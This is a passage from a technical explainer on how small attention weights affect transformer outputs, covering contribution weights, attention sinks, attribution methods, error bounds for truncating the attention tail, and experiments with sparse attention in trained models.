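The output is (0.30, 0). Token C has a sixth of A's attention weight, but its value vector is ten times as long as the output and points in the same direction, so its contribution weight is 0.10 × 10 × 1 = 1. Token A's value vector points slightly against the output, so its contribution weight is 0.60 × 1.7 × (−0.2) = −0.2. Multiplying attention weight by vector length alone ignores direction and makes the three tokens look almost equally important.

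Removing a token can change the output even if its contribution weight is near zero. Without A, the output would be (0.36, −0.30), about 40 degrees away from the original. But removing both A and B would leave the output unchanged, because their weighted vectors cancel. Weight times length gives the exact size of the change when one token's vector is removed. Contribution weights can be more useful for large groups, where the sideways parts of the vectors may cancel.

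Cunningham and Muça Cirone define the measure both for a single head and for a whole layer. In the layer version, o is the sum of all the heads' outputs, and the contribution weights sum to 1 across all tokens and heads. A head that adds almost nothing to the layer therefore has small contribution weights, even if one token dominates that head's output.

### How much can length and direction change?

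A cosine is never above 1, so a token's contribution weight cannot exceed its attention weight times its relative norm. For a token with a weight of 0.0003 to supply 10% of a head's output, its value vector would have to be at least 333 times as long as that output. This ratio is highest when a sink has made the output very short. If the output is a tenth as long as a typical value vector, and the token's vector is three times as long as a typical one, the ratio is 30 and the token supplies at most 0.9% of the output. Differences in length and direction can easily make a token with a weight of 0.02 contribute more than one with a weight of 0.1, but they will rarely make a single token with a weight of 0.0003 important within its head.

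Still, attention weights alone predict contributions poorly. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested how well different combinations of the three factors predict the layer version of the contribution weight in Llama-3.1-8B, using a collection of educational web pages called FineWeb-Edu. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each combination accounts for.

| Predictor | First token | All other tokens |
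|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Attention weight × relative norm | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative norm × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

The attention weight of the first token, which is usually a sink, barely predicts that token's influence. For the other tokens, the weight explains less than half of the variation in influence, and adding direction improves the prediction much more than adding length. But without the attention weight, length and direction together predict almost nothing for these tokens. Results were very similar on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

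The table is limited evidence about small weights. The contribution weight is defined as the product of the three factors, so the R² values describe how the factors vary inside the model, not how they affect its predictions. A few large contributions can also dominate R², so an R² of 0.834 is compatible with large relative errors for the smallest contributions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that length and direction vary most among tokens with attention weights below 0.2.

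### Removing the least and most important tokens

Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed tokens in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B to find out which measure best identifies the tokens a model needs. They used texts of up to 512 tokens from GSM8K and FineWeb-Edu. For every token in every head, they averaged a measure over all the positions that could attend to the token. They then zeroed the value vectors with the highest or lowest averages in each layer and recorded how much perplexity rose. The changes in one layer carried over into the next.

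They compared four measures:

- the attention weight
- the attention weight times the length of the value vector
- the same product divided by the length of the layer's output
- the absolute value of the contribution weight

If a measure ranks tokens well, removing its highest-ranked tokens should raise perplexity a lot and removing its lowest-ranked ones should raise it only a little. On GSM8K, contribution weights did best on both tests in all four models and at every removal rate, and attention weights generally did worst. Adding direction to the measure improved the results more than adding length. The measures ranked in much the same order on FineWeb-Edu, except in DeepSeek-7B when the highest-ranked tokens were removed. Llama-3.1-8B also kept its original accuracy on several question-answering and language tests at higher removal rates when tokens were dropped by contribution weight.

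Some tokens with low average attention weights must therefore matter more than others with higher weights. However, a token with a low average can still have a large weight at a few positions, and the experiment removes it at all of them, so it tests which tokens a head can do without rather than whether every small weight can be dropped. The experiment also left the remaining weights unchanged, whereas methods that drop tokens before softmax would renormalise them.

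The main experiments did not remove sinks, defined as tokens whose vectors had a cosine above 0.95 with the start-of-text marker. When sinks could be removed, removing the tokens with the largest attention weights made the models collapse immediately, because the sinks went first. Removing the lowest-ranked tokens also damaged Qwen3-8B early on, because this model relies on several sinks and most of the measures ranked some of them among the least important tokens. A token that adds little to the output by these measures can therefore still be necessary.

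### When many weak weights pull the same way

In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 0.708 of the attention on average but had a contribution weight of only 0.142. Its value vectors are short and tend to point away from those of other tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found an average cosine of about −0.2 between the first token's value vector and the others, and about 0.2 between any two of the others.

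A cosine of 0.2 between value vectors has a large effect on a sum of many small terms. Take 900 tokens, each with a weight of 0.0003 and a value vector of length 1. If the vectors pointed in unrelated directions, the weighted sum would have a length of about 0.009. With a cosine of 0.2 between each pair, the length is about 0.12, 13 times as much. Each token adds at most 0.0003 to the length, but together they push the output noticeably in their shared direction, whether or not any of them is relevant.

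Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that the sink counteracts this drift. They approximate the length of a head's output as

‖o‖ ≈ √(α²s² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²)

where α is the sink's attention weight, s the length of its value vector, κ the length of the other tokens' weighted average, and γ the dot product of that average with the sink's vector. Because γ is negative, the output is shortest when α is somewhat below 1. For example, with s = 0.2, κ = 1 and γ = −0.04, the shortest output has a length of 0.185 and occurs at α = 0.93. If the sink had all the weight, the length would be 0.2. The remaining 0.07 on other tokens helps to silence the head by cancelling part of the sink's own vector.

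To test the idea, the researchers looked at where the heads' outputs point. With the sink in place, short outputs lay outside the cone of directions that contains 90% of the other tokens' value vectors. When they set the sink's value vector to zero, the short outputs moved into the cone. In a second test, using 128 texts of 1,024 tokens, perplexity rose steadily as they gradually shortened the sink's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of the Llama model.

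These results show that the trained model depends on the sink's value vector and that this vector changes the direction of weak outputs. They don't establish that cancelling drift is why perplexity rises, because later layers may have adapted to a roughly constant vector from the sink. Gu and colleagues' models with an extra key whose value was zero predicted text as well as standard models, so models can learn to work without an opposing vector if they are trained without one from the start.

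### Setting one value vector to zero

The measures so far consider only the output of attention, but the layer then adds this output to the token's existing vector, rescales the result and passes it through a feed-forward network. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced value zeroing, which accounts for these steps and is available in Inseq. To measure how much token i depends on token j in a layer, the method sets j's value vector to zero in every head and runs the rest of the layer. It then computes the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between i's new and original output vectors. The queries, keys and attention weights stay the same, so zeroing j's value vector does not give the other tokens more weight.

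The researchers tested value zeroing on sentences in which one word determines the grammar of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do". When they hid the verb, BERT filled it in correctly for 96% of such sentences. Attention weights identified the decisive word less reliably than random numbers did, while value zeroing identified it better than the other measures of how tokens mix.

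As a further check, the researchers replaced each input word with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the right answer fell. The table shows the rank correlation between this drop and three of the measures, combined over all layers.

| Measure | Original BERT | BERT trained further on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Weight × length | 0.19 | 0.14 |
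| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing had the highest correlation, but at 0.31 it was modest. The experiments covered only BERT and two other encoders. They are strong evidence that attention weights can be misleading in short sentences with prominent sinks, but weaker evidence about models that generate long texts.

Value zeroing is also unsuited to judging small weights as a group, because it tests one token at a time and cosine distance is roughly proportional to the square of a small change. Suppose 900 tokens each have a weight of 0.0003 and a value vector of length 1. These vectors all point in the same direction, at right angles to the rest of the output vector, which also has length 1. Zeroing one of them gives a cosine distance of about 0.00000004. Adding up the 900 results gives 0.00004, but zeroing all 900 at once gives 0.035, nearly a thousand times as much.

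### Influence through other positions

A token with a near-zero weight in one layer may already have affected the output through other tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout to estimate this indirect influence. The method first averages each layer's attention weights A with the identity matrix I:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which carries each token's own vector forward unchanged. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows in a small worked example that multiplying the matrices of successive layers sums the influence over all possible paths.

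A two-layer model might process a text of three tokens, A, B and C, with C giving A a weight of only 0.001 in both layers. But B gives A a weight of 0.6 in the first layer, and C gives B a weight of 0.8 in the second. The path from A through B to C then has a strength of (0.5 × 0.6) × (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.12. The paths that use C's own weights on A add less than 0.001 in total. By this estimate, A accounts for 12% of C's final vector, although C hardly attends to it in either layer.

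The figure depends heavily on the assumption that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) found that the share from other tokens is well below half in models such as BERT. If attention supplied 20% in each layer instead of 50%, A's estimated share in the example would fall from 12% to 2%. However, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* points out that the residual connection also carries content that earlier layers collected from other tokens, so a token with a large residual share may still contain information from them. Rollout also ignores the lengths and directions of value vectors.

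Experiments that alter vectors inside a model give more direct evidence. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how information about a whole word reaches its last token. The researchers corrupted the vectors at the word's middle positions but not the tokens themselves, so any effect had to come from information those positions had received from elsewhere. Corrupting all the middle positions weakened the whole-word representation at the last token by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. For the five-token words, the combined loss was 1.6 times the sum of the losses from corrupting each position alone, because the other positions could partly compensate when only one was corrupted. Removing one route at a time can therefore underestimate indirect influence, just as removing one small weight at a time can underestimate the combined influence of the small weights.

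By the later layers, much of the relevant information may already have reached the last position. *KVComm* (2025) tested two Llama models by removing or keeping the vectors at different positions. In the later layers, accuracy on exam questions depended most on the last token's vector. If that vector already contains the relevant information from the question, a head at the last position can give the question's words very small weights even though the answer depends on them.

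### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's output. They studied networks that read a text word by word in both directions and then apply a single attention layer. For film reviews, the rank correlation of the attention weights was about 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the change in the output after deleting each word. They also showed that very different weights can produce the same prediction. For one negative review, randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006.

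This is probably partly because the vector at each word in these networks already contains information about its neighbours, so moving attention to another word need not change what the model receives. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on the film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the learned weights are not meaningless just because other suitable weights exist. They argued that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that a trained model would produce such weights. They did find the weak correlations convincing.

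In their own experiments, the importance of attention varied from task to task. They compared models that had to give every word the same weight with models that learned the weights, using F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. For telling business news from world news, the score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. For recognising diabetes in hospital records, it was 0.706 with equal weights and 0.775 with learned ones. They also transferred the learned weights to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.753 with the transferred weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.404 with equal weights. The learned weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered, even though other weights could sometimes give the same prediction.

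Neither side tested transformers, which have hundreds of heads and many more indirect routes. Averaged attention weights can reveal little in such models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. When the word was otherwise very likely, the attention mass on the forbidden word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These averages don't show why the model complied in some cases and not in others, though the cause may have been present in individual heads or in earlier processing.

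### Learning which heads to trust

Attention weights become more informative when researchers stop treating all heads alike. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed AT2, a method that learns from ablations how much each head's weights reveal about a token's influence. It computes the attribution of a source, which can be a token, a sentence or a longer passage, as

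attribution = θ₁A₁ + θ₂A₂ + … + θ_H A_H

Here H is the number of heads in the whole model, and Aₕ is the attention mass that head h gives to the source, averaged over the generated tokens that the user wants to explain. The coefficient θₕ sets how much head h counts. If all the coefficients are equal, the method is the same as plain averaging. Otherwise, a small weight in a useful head can contribute more than a large weight in another head. A weight of 0.01 in a head with a coefficient of 10 adds 0.1 to the attribution, while a weight of 0.3 in a head with a coefficient of 0.1 adds only 0.03.

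To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 examples and ran 32 ablations on each. Each time, they hid a random set of tokens, half of them on average, from all heads in all layers and recorded how probable the model's original answer remained. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed attributions of the visible tokens tracked these probabilities as closely as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but has to be done only once. Afterwards, AT2 can attribute a new answer in less than half the time of a single run, even if it has to recompute the attention weights.

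The researchers compared AT2 with plain averaging, with gradients, and with a method that runs 32 to 256 new ablations for every answer. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summarizing given texts and answering questions about them. They also tested how the answers of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, depended on its written thoughts. One test removed the five sources with the highest attributions and measured how much less probable the answer became. Another removed random sets of sources and checked whether the attributions predicted the effects.

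AT2 beat plain averaging and gradients throughout, and performed about as well as the method that runs many new ablations for each answer. Averaging did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 worked about equally well whether its training examples came from the task itself or from a general collection, so its coefficients carried over to new material. The largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of the other two models.

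On HotpotQA, where the answer depends on two passages among many irrelevant ones, the models answered better when given only the passages that AT2 ranked highest. Selecting passages by average attention helped less.

Hiding a token from every head removes its direct and indirect influence, so AT2 learns to predict both. But AT2's only inputs are the direct attention weights, so a token with near-zero weights in every head always gets an attribution near zero. Even so, AT2 closely matches repeated ablations, so in these tasks the most influential tokens seem to receive a noticeable weight in at least some of the heads it relies on. A long passage can still get a high attribution when no single token in it has a large weight, because AT2 adds up the weights of all the passage's tokens.

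## How much does one head's output change when its small weights are removed?

Removing a head's small attention weights takes their value vectors out of the sum that the head computes. If the method also renormalises the remaining weights, each kept value vector counts for more. Tzachristas and colleagues derive the exact size of the change for top-k attention, which keeps only the k tokens with the highest scores.

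### How far the weights move

The total variation distance between the full and the renormalised weights is half the sum of all the changes in weight, ignoring their signs.

The tail weights drop to zero, so their absolute changes add up to τ. The kept weights summed to 1 − τ before and sum to 1 afterwards, and none of them decreases, so their changes also add up to τ. The distance is half the total absolute change of 2τ, so it equals the tail mass τ.

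The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a second standard measure, also depends only on the tail mass τ. Every kept weight grows by the same factor, 1 / (1 − τ), so the divergence of the truncated weights from the full ones is −ln(1 − τ). For τ = 0.05, this is 0.051. Neither measure depends on the value vectors.

### How far the output moves

Let a be the average value vector of the kept tokens and b that of the tail, both weighted by attention. The full output is then

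o = (1 − τ)a + τb

With renormalisation, the truncated output is simply a. The difference is

o − a = τ(b − a)

so the output moves by τ‖b − a‖, the tail mass times the distance between the two averages. Without renormalisation, the truncated output is (1 − τ)a and the output moves by τ‖b‖. The proof never uses the fact that the kept tokens have the highest scores, so both results hold for any choice of kept tokens.

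*SpargeAttention2* (2026) splits the renormalised error into the same two parts, τb from the dropped tokens and −τa from the rescaling. Rescaling can increase or reduce the total error. It reduces the error when b − a is shorter than b, which happens when b's component along a is more than half of a's length.

### Three hundred weights of 0.001

Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5 and 0.2 to two tokens and 0.001 to each of 300 others, and all the value vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If we keep only the two largest weights, τ is 0.3.

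The 300 weighted tail vectors add up to a vector of length 0.001 × √300 ≈ 0.017, while the full output has a length of 0.539. Dropping the tail without renormalising therefore changes the output by 3%. Renormalising multiplies the two kept weights by 1 / 0.7, which lengthens the output to 0.769 and changes it by 43%. The output's direction changes by less than two degrees, so nearly all of the error is in its length.

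If the 300 tail vectors are instead identical, but still at right angles to the two kept ones, their weighted sum has a length of 0.3 and the full output has a length of 0.616. Dropping the tail then changes the output by 49%, or by 61% with renormalisation, and rotates it by 29 degrees in both cases. In a third case, every tail vector equals the kept tokens' average, a.

| Tail vectors | Length of full output | Change without renormalising | Change with renormalising |
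|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles to one another | 0.539 | 3% | 43% |
| Identical, at right angles to the kept vectors | 0.616 | 49% | 61% |
| Equal to the kept tokens' average | 0.769 | 30% | 0% |

The tail mass is 0.3 in every row, so it isn't enough to tell these cases apart. In the first row, the tail vectors nearly cancel out, so they add almost no content, but their share of the attention still makes the output smaller. In the second, they point in similar directions and add content that the kept tokens cannot replace. In the third, renormalising makes up for the missing tail exactly.

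The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the token's existing vector before it rescales anything, so it does not correct a wrong scale in one head. An output that is 43% too long therefore has too much influence on the sum.

### Does renormalising help in practice?

Experimental results are mixed. In *Re-ttention*, Chen, Mills and colleagues (2025) tested CogVideoX-2B, a transformer that generates videos by removing noise in repeated steps. They let each token attend only to a window around it, which excluded 66% of the attention weights. When they removed these weights after softmax, without rescaling the others, the model still drew a panda playing a guitar, with its chair and background. When they excluded the tokens before softmax, which renormalises the remaining weights, the picture was noisy and jumbled. This comparison relies on example images, and the window excluded distant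 tokens regardless of their weights.

In nine language models, Mudarisov and colleagues found that renormalising can greatly reduce the number of tokens needed to keep prediction errors close to normal.

The output formula suggests one possible reason for the difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, value vectors of tokens other than the sink have an average cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Suppose all value vectors have length 1, every pair has this cosine, and the tail is long. If a head divides its kept weight equally among k tokens, the squared length of a is 0.2 + 0.8/k, while the dot product of a and b is 0.2. Renormalising then gives the smaller error when k is above 4. It therefore increases the error for a head that keeps one or two dominant tokens, as in the first row of the table, and reduces it for a head that keeps dozens of similar weights. This calculation leaves out sinks, whose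 short value vectors change the result.

### Bounds on the output error

The exact error depends on b, and computing b means reading the whole tail. Tzachristas and colleagues therefore give three upper limits on the error with renormalisation:

- 2Cτ, where C is the length of the longest value vector
- Dτ, where D is the largest distance between a kept value vector and a tail one
- S√(τ / (1 − τ)), where S² is the attention-weighted variance of the value vectors around the output

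The first limit holds because neither average can be longer than C, so the two are at most 2C apart. The second holds because b − a is a weighted average of differences between one tail vector and one kept vector, and none of these is longer than D. The third holds because variance splits into a part within the two groups and a part between them, and the second part, τ(1 − τ)‖b − a‖², cannot exceed S².

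In the example with vectors at right angles, the three limits are 0.60, 0.42 and 0.55, and the actual error is 0.23, just over half the smallest limit. When the tail vectors are identical, the smallest limit is still 0.42, but the actual error is 0.38, which is close to the limit.

Tzachristas and colleagues also show how to choose the kept tokens to minimize D, by connecting all the value vectors in a tree and cutting one edge. This method has little practical use because it doesn't use the attention weights. When all the value vectors are at right angles to each other, every split has the same D, even one that keeps a single token with a weight of 0.001. The method also has to compare all pairs of value vectors, which takes far more computation than one head's attention at one position.

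### A small tail mass next to a short output

Removing small weights can cause an error that is small compared with the value vectors but large compared with the output. The head in the earlier example gives 0.8 to a sink, 0.1 and 0.02 to two content tokens, and 0.001 to each of 80 others. Suppose the sink's value vector is zero and all the others have length 1. Keeping the first three tokens removes a total weight of only 0.08.

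If the content vectors are at right angles to one another, dropping the tail and renormalising changes the output by 12%. If the 80 tail vectors are identical, the change is 62%. This is slightly more than in the earlier example with a tail mass of 0.3, because the sink shortens the whole output vector.

Li (2026), in *Certified Sparse Attention via Perturbed Retrieval*, measured how common such short outputs are. For each head, Li computed

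M = √(α₁‖v₁‖² + α₂‖v₂‖² + … + αₙ‖vₙ‖²)

which is a typical length of the value vectors, and divided it by the length of the output. The ratio is 1 if all the vectors are identical and grows as they cancel. It is 1.9 for the example with 300 small weights at right angles, and 4.4 for the one with a sink. In Llama-3.1-8B on texts of about 16,000 tokens, the median was 3.6, and a tenth of the values were above 8.7. An error of 0.1M is therefore 36% of the output's length at the median and 87% at the higher value.

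Li also measured the error of exact top-k attention in Llama and Qwen models on texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each head kept only the tokens with the highest true scores, at most about 3% of the total. In a tenth of cases, the error exceeded 0.07M to 0.11M, depending on the model and texts. Multiplying by the median ratio from Llama suggests that these errors are roughly 24–39% of a typical output, but the heads with the largest errors may have atypical ratios. Evidently, the error is not necessarily small even when a head keeps the right tokens.

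### Certifying the tail mass before scoring every key

To guarantee an error limit and still save work, a program has to show that τ is small without computing all the scores. Tzachristas and colleagues propose two ways to do this.

One uses the gap Δ between the lowest kept score and the highest score in the tail. Each of the k kept exponentials is at least as large as the smallest of them, and each of the n − k tail exponentials is at most as large as the largest in the tail. Therefore

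τ ≤ 1 / (1 + e^Δ · k / (n − k))

With 10,000 tokens and k = 32, the gap must be about 15 to guarantee a tail mass of at most 0.0001. Real scores rarely have such a gap at a chosen k. In BERT, with texts of 128 to 512 tokens and k = 16, guaranteeing a tail mass of at most 0.01 required a gap of 6.5 to 8. The average gap was below 0.1, and no position had a large enough gap. Even on paragraphs averaging 15 tokens, with k about 13, the gap was large enough only 1.8% of the time.

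The other method adds up what the tail could contain at most. Before the query arrives, the program sorts the keys into cells of similar vectors and stores each cell's centre c and radius r. No key in the cell can then have a score above

U = (q · c + ‖q‖r) / √d

because a key's distance from the centre can add at most ‖q‖r to the dot product. The program scores the keys in the most promising cells first. Let A be the sum of exponentials of the kept tokens, and B that of the tokens it has scored but not kept. If an unscored cell i contains mᵢ keys, all these cells together contribute at most

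R = m₁exp(U₁) + m₂exp(U₂) + …

and the tail mass satisfies

τ ≤ (B + R) / (A + B + R)

The program stops when this limit falls below the chosen tolerance. Otherwise it opens another cell or keeps more tokens. In the worst case it scores every key, so R becomes zero and the limit equals the true tail mass.

Suppose a program has scored 1,000 of 10,000 keys and, measured relative to the highest score, A is 5 and B is 0.02. If each of the other 9,000 keys must score at least 13 below the highest, R is at most 0.020 and the tail mass is below 0.01, so the program can skip the remaining 90% of the keys. If the cells only guarantee a difference of 10, R could be up to 0.41 and the tail mass up to 0.08, so the program has to continue.

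Tzachristas and colleagues' printed formula for this search counts exp(U) once per cell instead of once per key. With 100 keys per cell, it would give a limit of about 0.005 in the second case, and the search would stop too early, because the true tail mass could be 16 times as large. Multiplying exp(U) by the number of keys in each cell fixes the proof.

Li stores a copy of the keys with only 4 bits per number and uses it to calculate an upper limit on the score of each key, instead of each cell. The limit is the approximate score plus the largest possible rounding error. The program still has to scan all the compressed keys. This scan and the random numbers the method needs together use 16.4% as much memory traffic as dense attention. Li uses these limits to certify an estimate that includes a random sample of the tail, so the guarantee is probabilistic. In 120 test configurations, no measured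 error exceeded its target.

### Savings of two to four times

Tzachristas and colleagues report that certified truncation can reduce the number of scored keys by a factor of 2 to 4 on average. The table gives the text length divided by the average number of tokens a BERT head has to keep.

| Allowed tail mass | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
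| 0.02 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The researchers got these figures by computing all of BERT's attention weights, sorting them and counting how many each head needed, rather than by running the search. A search must score every token it keeps, and usually others before it can prove that the rest are negligible. The search's actual savings on these texts would therefore be smaller than these ratios.

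Keeping a fixed number of tokens would not work as well. When only the 16 tokens with the largest weights were kept, the tail mass (the total weight of the removed tokens) averaged 0.16 at a length of 128 tokens and 0.26 at 512. Even at 128 tokens, it was above 0.57 in one case in twenty. To guarantee a small tail mass, the number of kept tokens has to adapt to each head and position.

For longer contexts, Tzachristas and colleagues used only artificial scores, drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Reaching a tail mass of 0.01 required keeping 91% of the tokens at context lengths of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, as the Gaussian score rule predicts. Removing the other 9% would save less than a tenth of the work. The factor of 2 to 4 therefore applies to an encoder with at most 512 tokens and is weak evidence about current generative models. Their strong sinks may let a head reach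 the same tail mass with fewer tokens, but the resulting error can be larger relative to the output.

### Why one head's bound does not cover the model

When truncation changes a head's output in the first layer, the second layer computes its queries, keys and values from altered vectors. A certificate for the second layer compares truncated attention with full attention over those altered vectors, not over the vectors the original model would have produced. Every certificate can therefore be correct while the model's computation moves further and further from the original.

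Later layers can also magnify an error. If a changed vector lowers one token's score by 2 relative to another's, the ratio of their weights falls by a factor of 7.4. Bounding the final error requires knowing how much a change in each later layer's input can change its output, and how the errors of different heads combine. Neither can be determined from τ and a single head's value vectors. If the altered model picks a different token from the original model, the two then continue from different texts.

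Making Li's probabilistic certificates more reliable does not extend them from separate attention calculations to the model's output. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so generating 512 tokens takes about 524,000 of these calculations. For all the certificates to hold with 95% probability, each can have at most about a one-in-ten-million chance of failing. In Li's tests, this required reading 1.5 to 1.7 times as many keys. Li states that even then the result is "not a guarantee on the model's outputs". *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) states the same limit for its own theorem about the error of top-k attention.

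The difference matters when engineers use such a bound to justify removing tokens. Sun, Wei and Hsieh (2026), in *Very Efficient Listwise Multimodal Reranking for Long Documents*, prove the bound 2Cτ for a model that ranks pages by how well they answer a question. Their method discards some image tokens before the language model processes the pages, so those tokens are missing from every layer. It chooses them by their similarity to the question, which has a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the model's attention in the middle and later layers. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a small error, because the discarded tokens might have received substantial attention. Even so, discarding half of the image tokens only reduced the share of questions with a correct top page from 70.0% to 68.9%.

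Large errors in individual heads do not always harm a model's answers. When Li compared methods that read about the same amount of data, the strongest alternatives to the certified method scored as well as it did on the tested tasks, even though their largest errors in single heads were at least 4.9 times as large.

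## How well do trained models work when small weights are removed?

A large error in one head does not always change a model's answer, so researchers also remove small weights throughout a trained model and test it on real tasks. When each head uses only a few per cent of the tokens, large recent models often answer questions about a long text almost as accurately as before. Accuracy can fall much more in smaller models and in models that reason at length before answering.

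### Early tests on encoders and translation models

In 2021, Ji and colleagues set every attention weight below a threshold to zero in BERT and RoBERTa, without retraining. Performance fell by only 0.1% to 1.3% with about 80% of the weights at zero, or somewhat fewer if that count included padding. RoBERTa was more sensitive to the removal on sentiment analysis than on question answering. A threshold of 0.001 removed roughly 80% of the weights. In a text of 400 tokens, 320 weights below 0.001 can make up at most 0.32 of a token's attention, and they probably made up much less, because many were far below the threshold.

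The exact sizes of the remaining weights also mattered little. When Ji and colleagues removed the weights below 0.001 and rounded the others to eight possible values, RoBERTa lost 0.8% of its accuracy on question answering.

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested whether attention weights need to depend on the text. For each head, they averaged the weights over many texts and used these fixed averages for new texts. They did this in two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and trained a small classifier on each altered model's vectors. Replacing the weights in all heads lowered scores on six tasks by 8% on average, while replacing them in half the heads usually made little difference. The table gives the smaller RoBERTa model's scores, where 1 is perfect.

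| Task | Normal attention | Fixed average weights | All weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment analysis | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

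Fixed weights worked well partly because many heads have a regular pattern. In about 90% of them, each token mostly attended to itself or its neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on BERT-style special tokens. The small loss on paraphrases is weak evidence for fixed weights, since the model did almost as well there with no attention. The models that performed best to begin with lost the most. The experiment shows that many heads can do without weights fitted to each text, but it is only indirect evidence about small weights, because a fixed average still contains them.

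In *On Sparsifying Encoder Outputs in Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Zhang, Titov and Sennrich (2020) removed whole source tokens instead of single weights. They put a gate on each vector that the encoder passes to the decoder, then trained the model further with a penalty for every open gate. In English–German translation, closing 46.7% of the gates lowered the BLEU score, which measures similarity to reference translations, from 27.59 to 27.06. For summaries of several documents, closing 71.5% of the gates lowered the score on a similar measure from 39.20 to 38.75. The gates closed first on punctuation and function words.

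However, the encoder had already processed every word before the gates closed. Zhang and colleagues found that attention in its last layer became more spread out at the kept tokens, which suggests that information from the words about to be dropped was moving into these tokens. When they also put gates between the encoder's layers, the model dropped nothing after the first two layers, about 9% of the tokens after each of the next three, and 34% after the last. The encoder evidently needed most of the words to process the sentence, even though the decoder could do without many of them.

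### Keeping one token in fifty

In *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) tested 20 generative models that had not been trained to work without small attention weights. Each head used exact top-k attention while the model generated its answer. At 50× sparsity, each head kept 2% of the tokens.

One test, RULER-HARD, has six tasks that involve finding or combining facts in a text of 32,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell from 60 to 38, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed within 3 points of its score with dense attention. Scores for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 models hardly changed at any model size.

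Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 combine standard attention with local layers. Qwen3.5 combines it with linear attention layers, which update a fixed-size summary as each token arrives. Top-k selection does not apply to this summary, so a token that every standard head drops can still influence the answer through it. The Qwen3.5 results are therefore good evidence that the model can do without small weights, but weaker evidence that a model with only standard attention could.

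Qwen3.5-27B stayed within about two points of its dense-attention score on RULER-HARD, on LOFT (questions about document collections of up to 128,000 tokens), and on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. On RULER-HARD, it came close to its dense score when each head kept only 4 to 32 selected tokens plus 64 sink tokens. The smallest Qwen3.5 model reached only 87% of its dense score even with 128 selected tokens. On LOFT, models needed to keep about the same share of tokens whether the text was 32,000 or 128,000 tokens long.

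### A test with a coding agent

Joshi and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-27B fix real software bugs from SWE-bench. The model worked as an agent, running commands and reading their output for up to 250 steps per bug. Each head always kept 128 sink tokens and the 128 most recent tokens in addition to its top 2%, so it read about 3.8% of the tokens in total. A second sparse version read about 22%.

| Tasks counted | Dense | 22% read | 3.8% read |
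|---|---|---|---|
| 58 for which all three versions produced a testable fix | 77.6% | 79.3% | 75.9% |
| 70, including runs that reached the step limit | 71.4% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| All tasks with a recorded result (110–114) | 61.4% | 53.1% | 51.8% |

The first row favours sparse attention, because it leaves out every task on which a sparse version failed to finish. The sparse versions each reached the step limit without submitting a fix 11 times, compared with 4 times for the dense version, and they sometimes got stuck repeating commands. The last row favours dense attention, because the software for sparse attention crashed or stalled in many of the runs.

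If the runs lost to technical failures had succeeded as often as those in the first row, the rates for all tasks would be about 68%, 66% and 62%. These estimates are probably too high for the sparse versions, because the software has more time to crash on long, difficult tasks. A small loss therefore seems likely at a read of 3.8%, but the test is too small to measure it precisely; the gap in the second row, for example, is three tasks.

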